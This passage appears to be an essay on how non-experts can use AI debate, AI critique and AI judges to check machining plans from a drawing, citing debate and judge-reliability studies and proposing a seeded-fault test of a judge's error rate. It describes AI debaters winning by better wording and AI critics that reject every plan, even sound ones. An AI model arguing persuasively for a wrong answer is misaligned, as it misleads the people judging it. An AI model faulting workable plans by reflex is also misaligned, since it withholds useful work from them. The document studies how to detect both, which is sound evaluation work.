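In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), human judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine.

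Those quotations are a good reason for caution about machining. A genuine sentence from the text can often settle a dispute about a story. Some disputes about the pin can be settled in a similar way. If one model says that the collet block leaves room for the drill, its opponent can point out that the block covers the last half inch of the shank and the hole is a quarter of an inch from the tip. The non-expert can check both numbers and sketch the setup, but might never have thought to compare the two without the debate.

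Suppose one model's argument is that light pressure from the tailstock won't bow the shank, and the other's is that a quarter-inch shank is too slender to take it. Both arguments sound plausible, and the drawing doesn't show which is right. A non-expert would have to choose the more persuasive one, which may just be better worded. The debate still gives them a specific question to take to a machinist.

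A critique is simpler to arrange, because one model lists the faults in another's answer. It is most useful when it gives the reader something to check for each fault, such as "the passes remove only 0.150 inch, but the plan needs 0.1875." Evidence without a verdict helped the fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity*, so a non-expert could ask the critic to name the conflicting step and dimension and leave out its overall opinion.

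An AI judge's explanations may be least reliable where people most need them. Nie and colleagues asked reviewers to read their AI judge's reasoning about four models' answers to 25 questions each. For three of the models, the AI judge and the reviewers rejected every answer, and the reviewers rated 96–100% of the reasoning as accurate. For the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI judge passed three answers, of which the reviewers accepted one, and they rated only 76% of the reasoning as accurate. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if plausible answers are harder to criticize than bad ones.

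Some critics also find fault with anything. A non-expert can test for this by submitting a plan that a workshop has already used successfully. If the model calls that plan unworkable too, its objections to the new plan are weak evidence against it unless the non-expert can confirm them.

### Trying a judge on machining plans

Much of this evidence comes from outside engineering. *PRBench* covers law and finance, *BenGER* covers German law, *CLEXEVAL* covers medicine, and *UQ* covers topics from mathematics to science fiction. Han and Kim used summaries and conversations. The engineering studies graded calculations, sketches and CAD models. None of them had an AI judge grade machining plans made from a drawing, so none provides an error rate for that task.

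The other fields still help predict which parts of the job an AI judge could do. An AI judge with a machinist's criteria could probably check whether the plan states the right shank diameter, since this resembles the tasks in *PRBench*. It is harder to predict how well a judge without criteria would decide whether the clamp is rigid enough, because answers in a field like law don't involve physical problems such as vibration.

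A workshop could measure the AI judge's error rate by giving it plans known to work and copies that each contain one serious fault. If the judge rejects 30 out of 30 varied faulty copies, it probably accepts fewer than about 10% of plans with faults of that kind. The working plans show whether it rejects everything. A second machinist should grade the same plans without seeing the first one's verdicts. If the two disagree about a plan, the AI judge's verdict on it can't fairly count as right or wrong until someone cuts the part.
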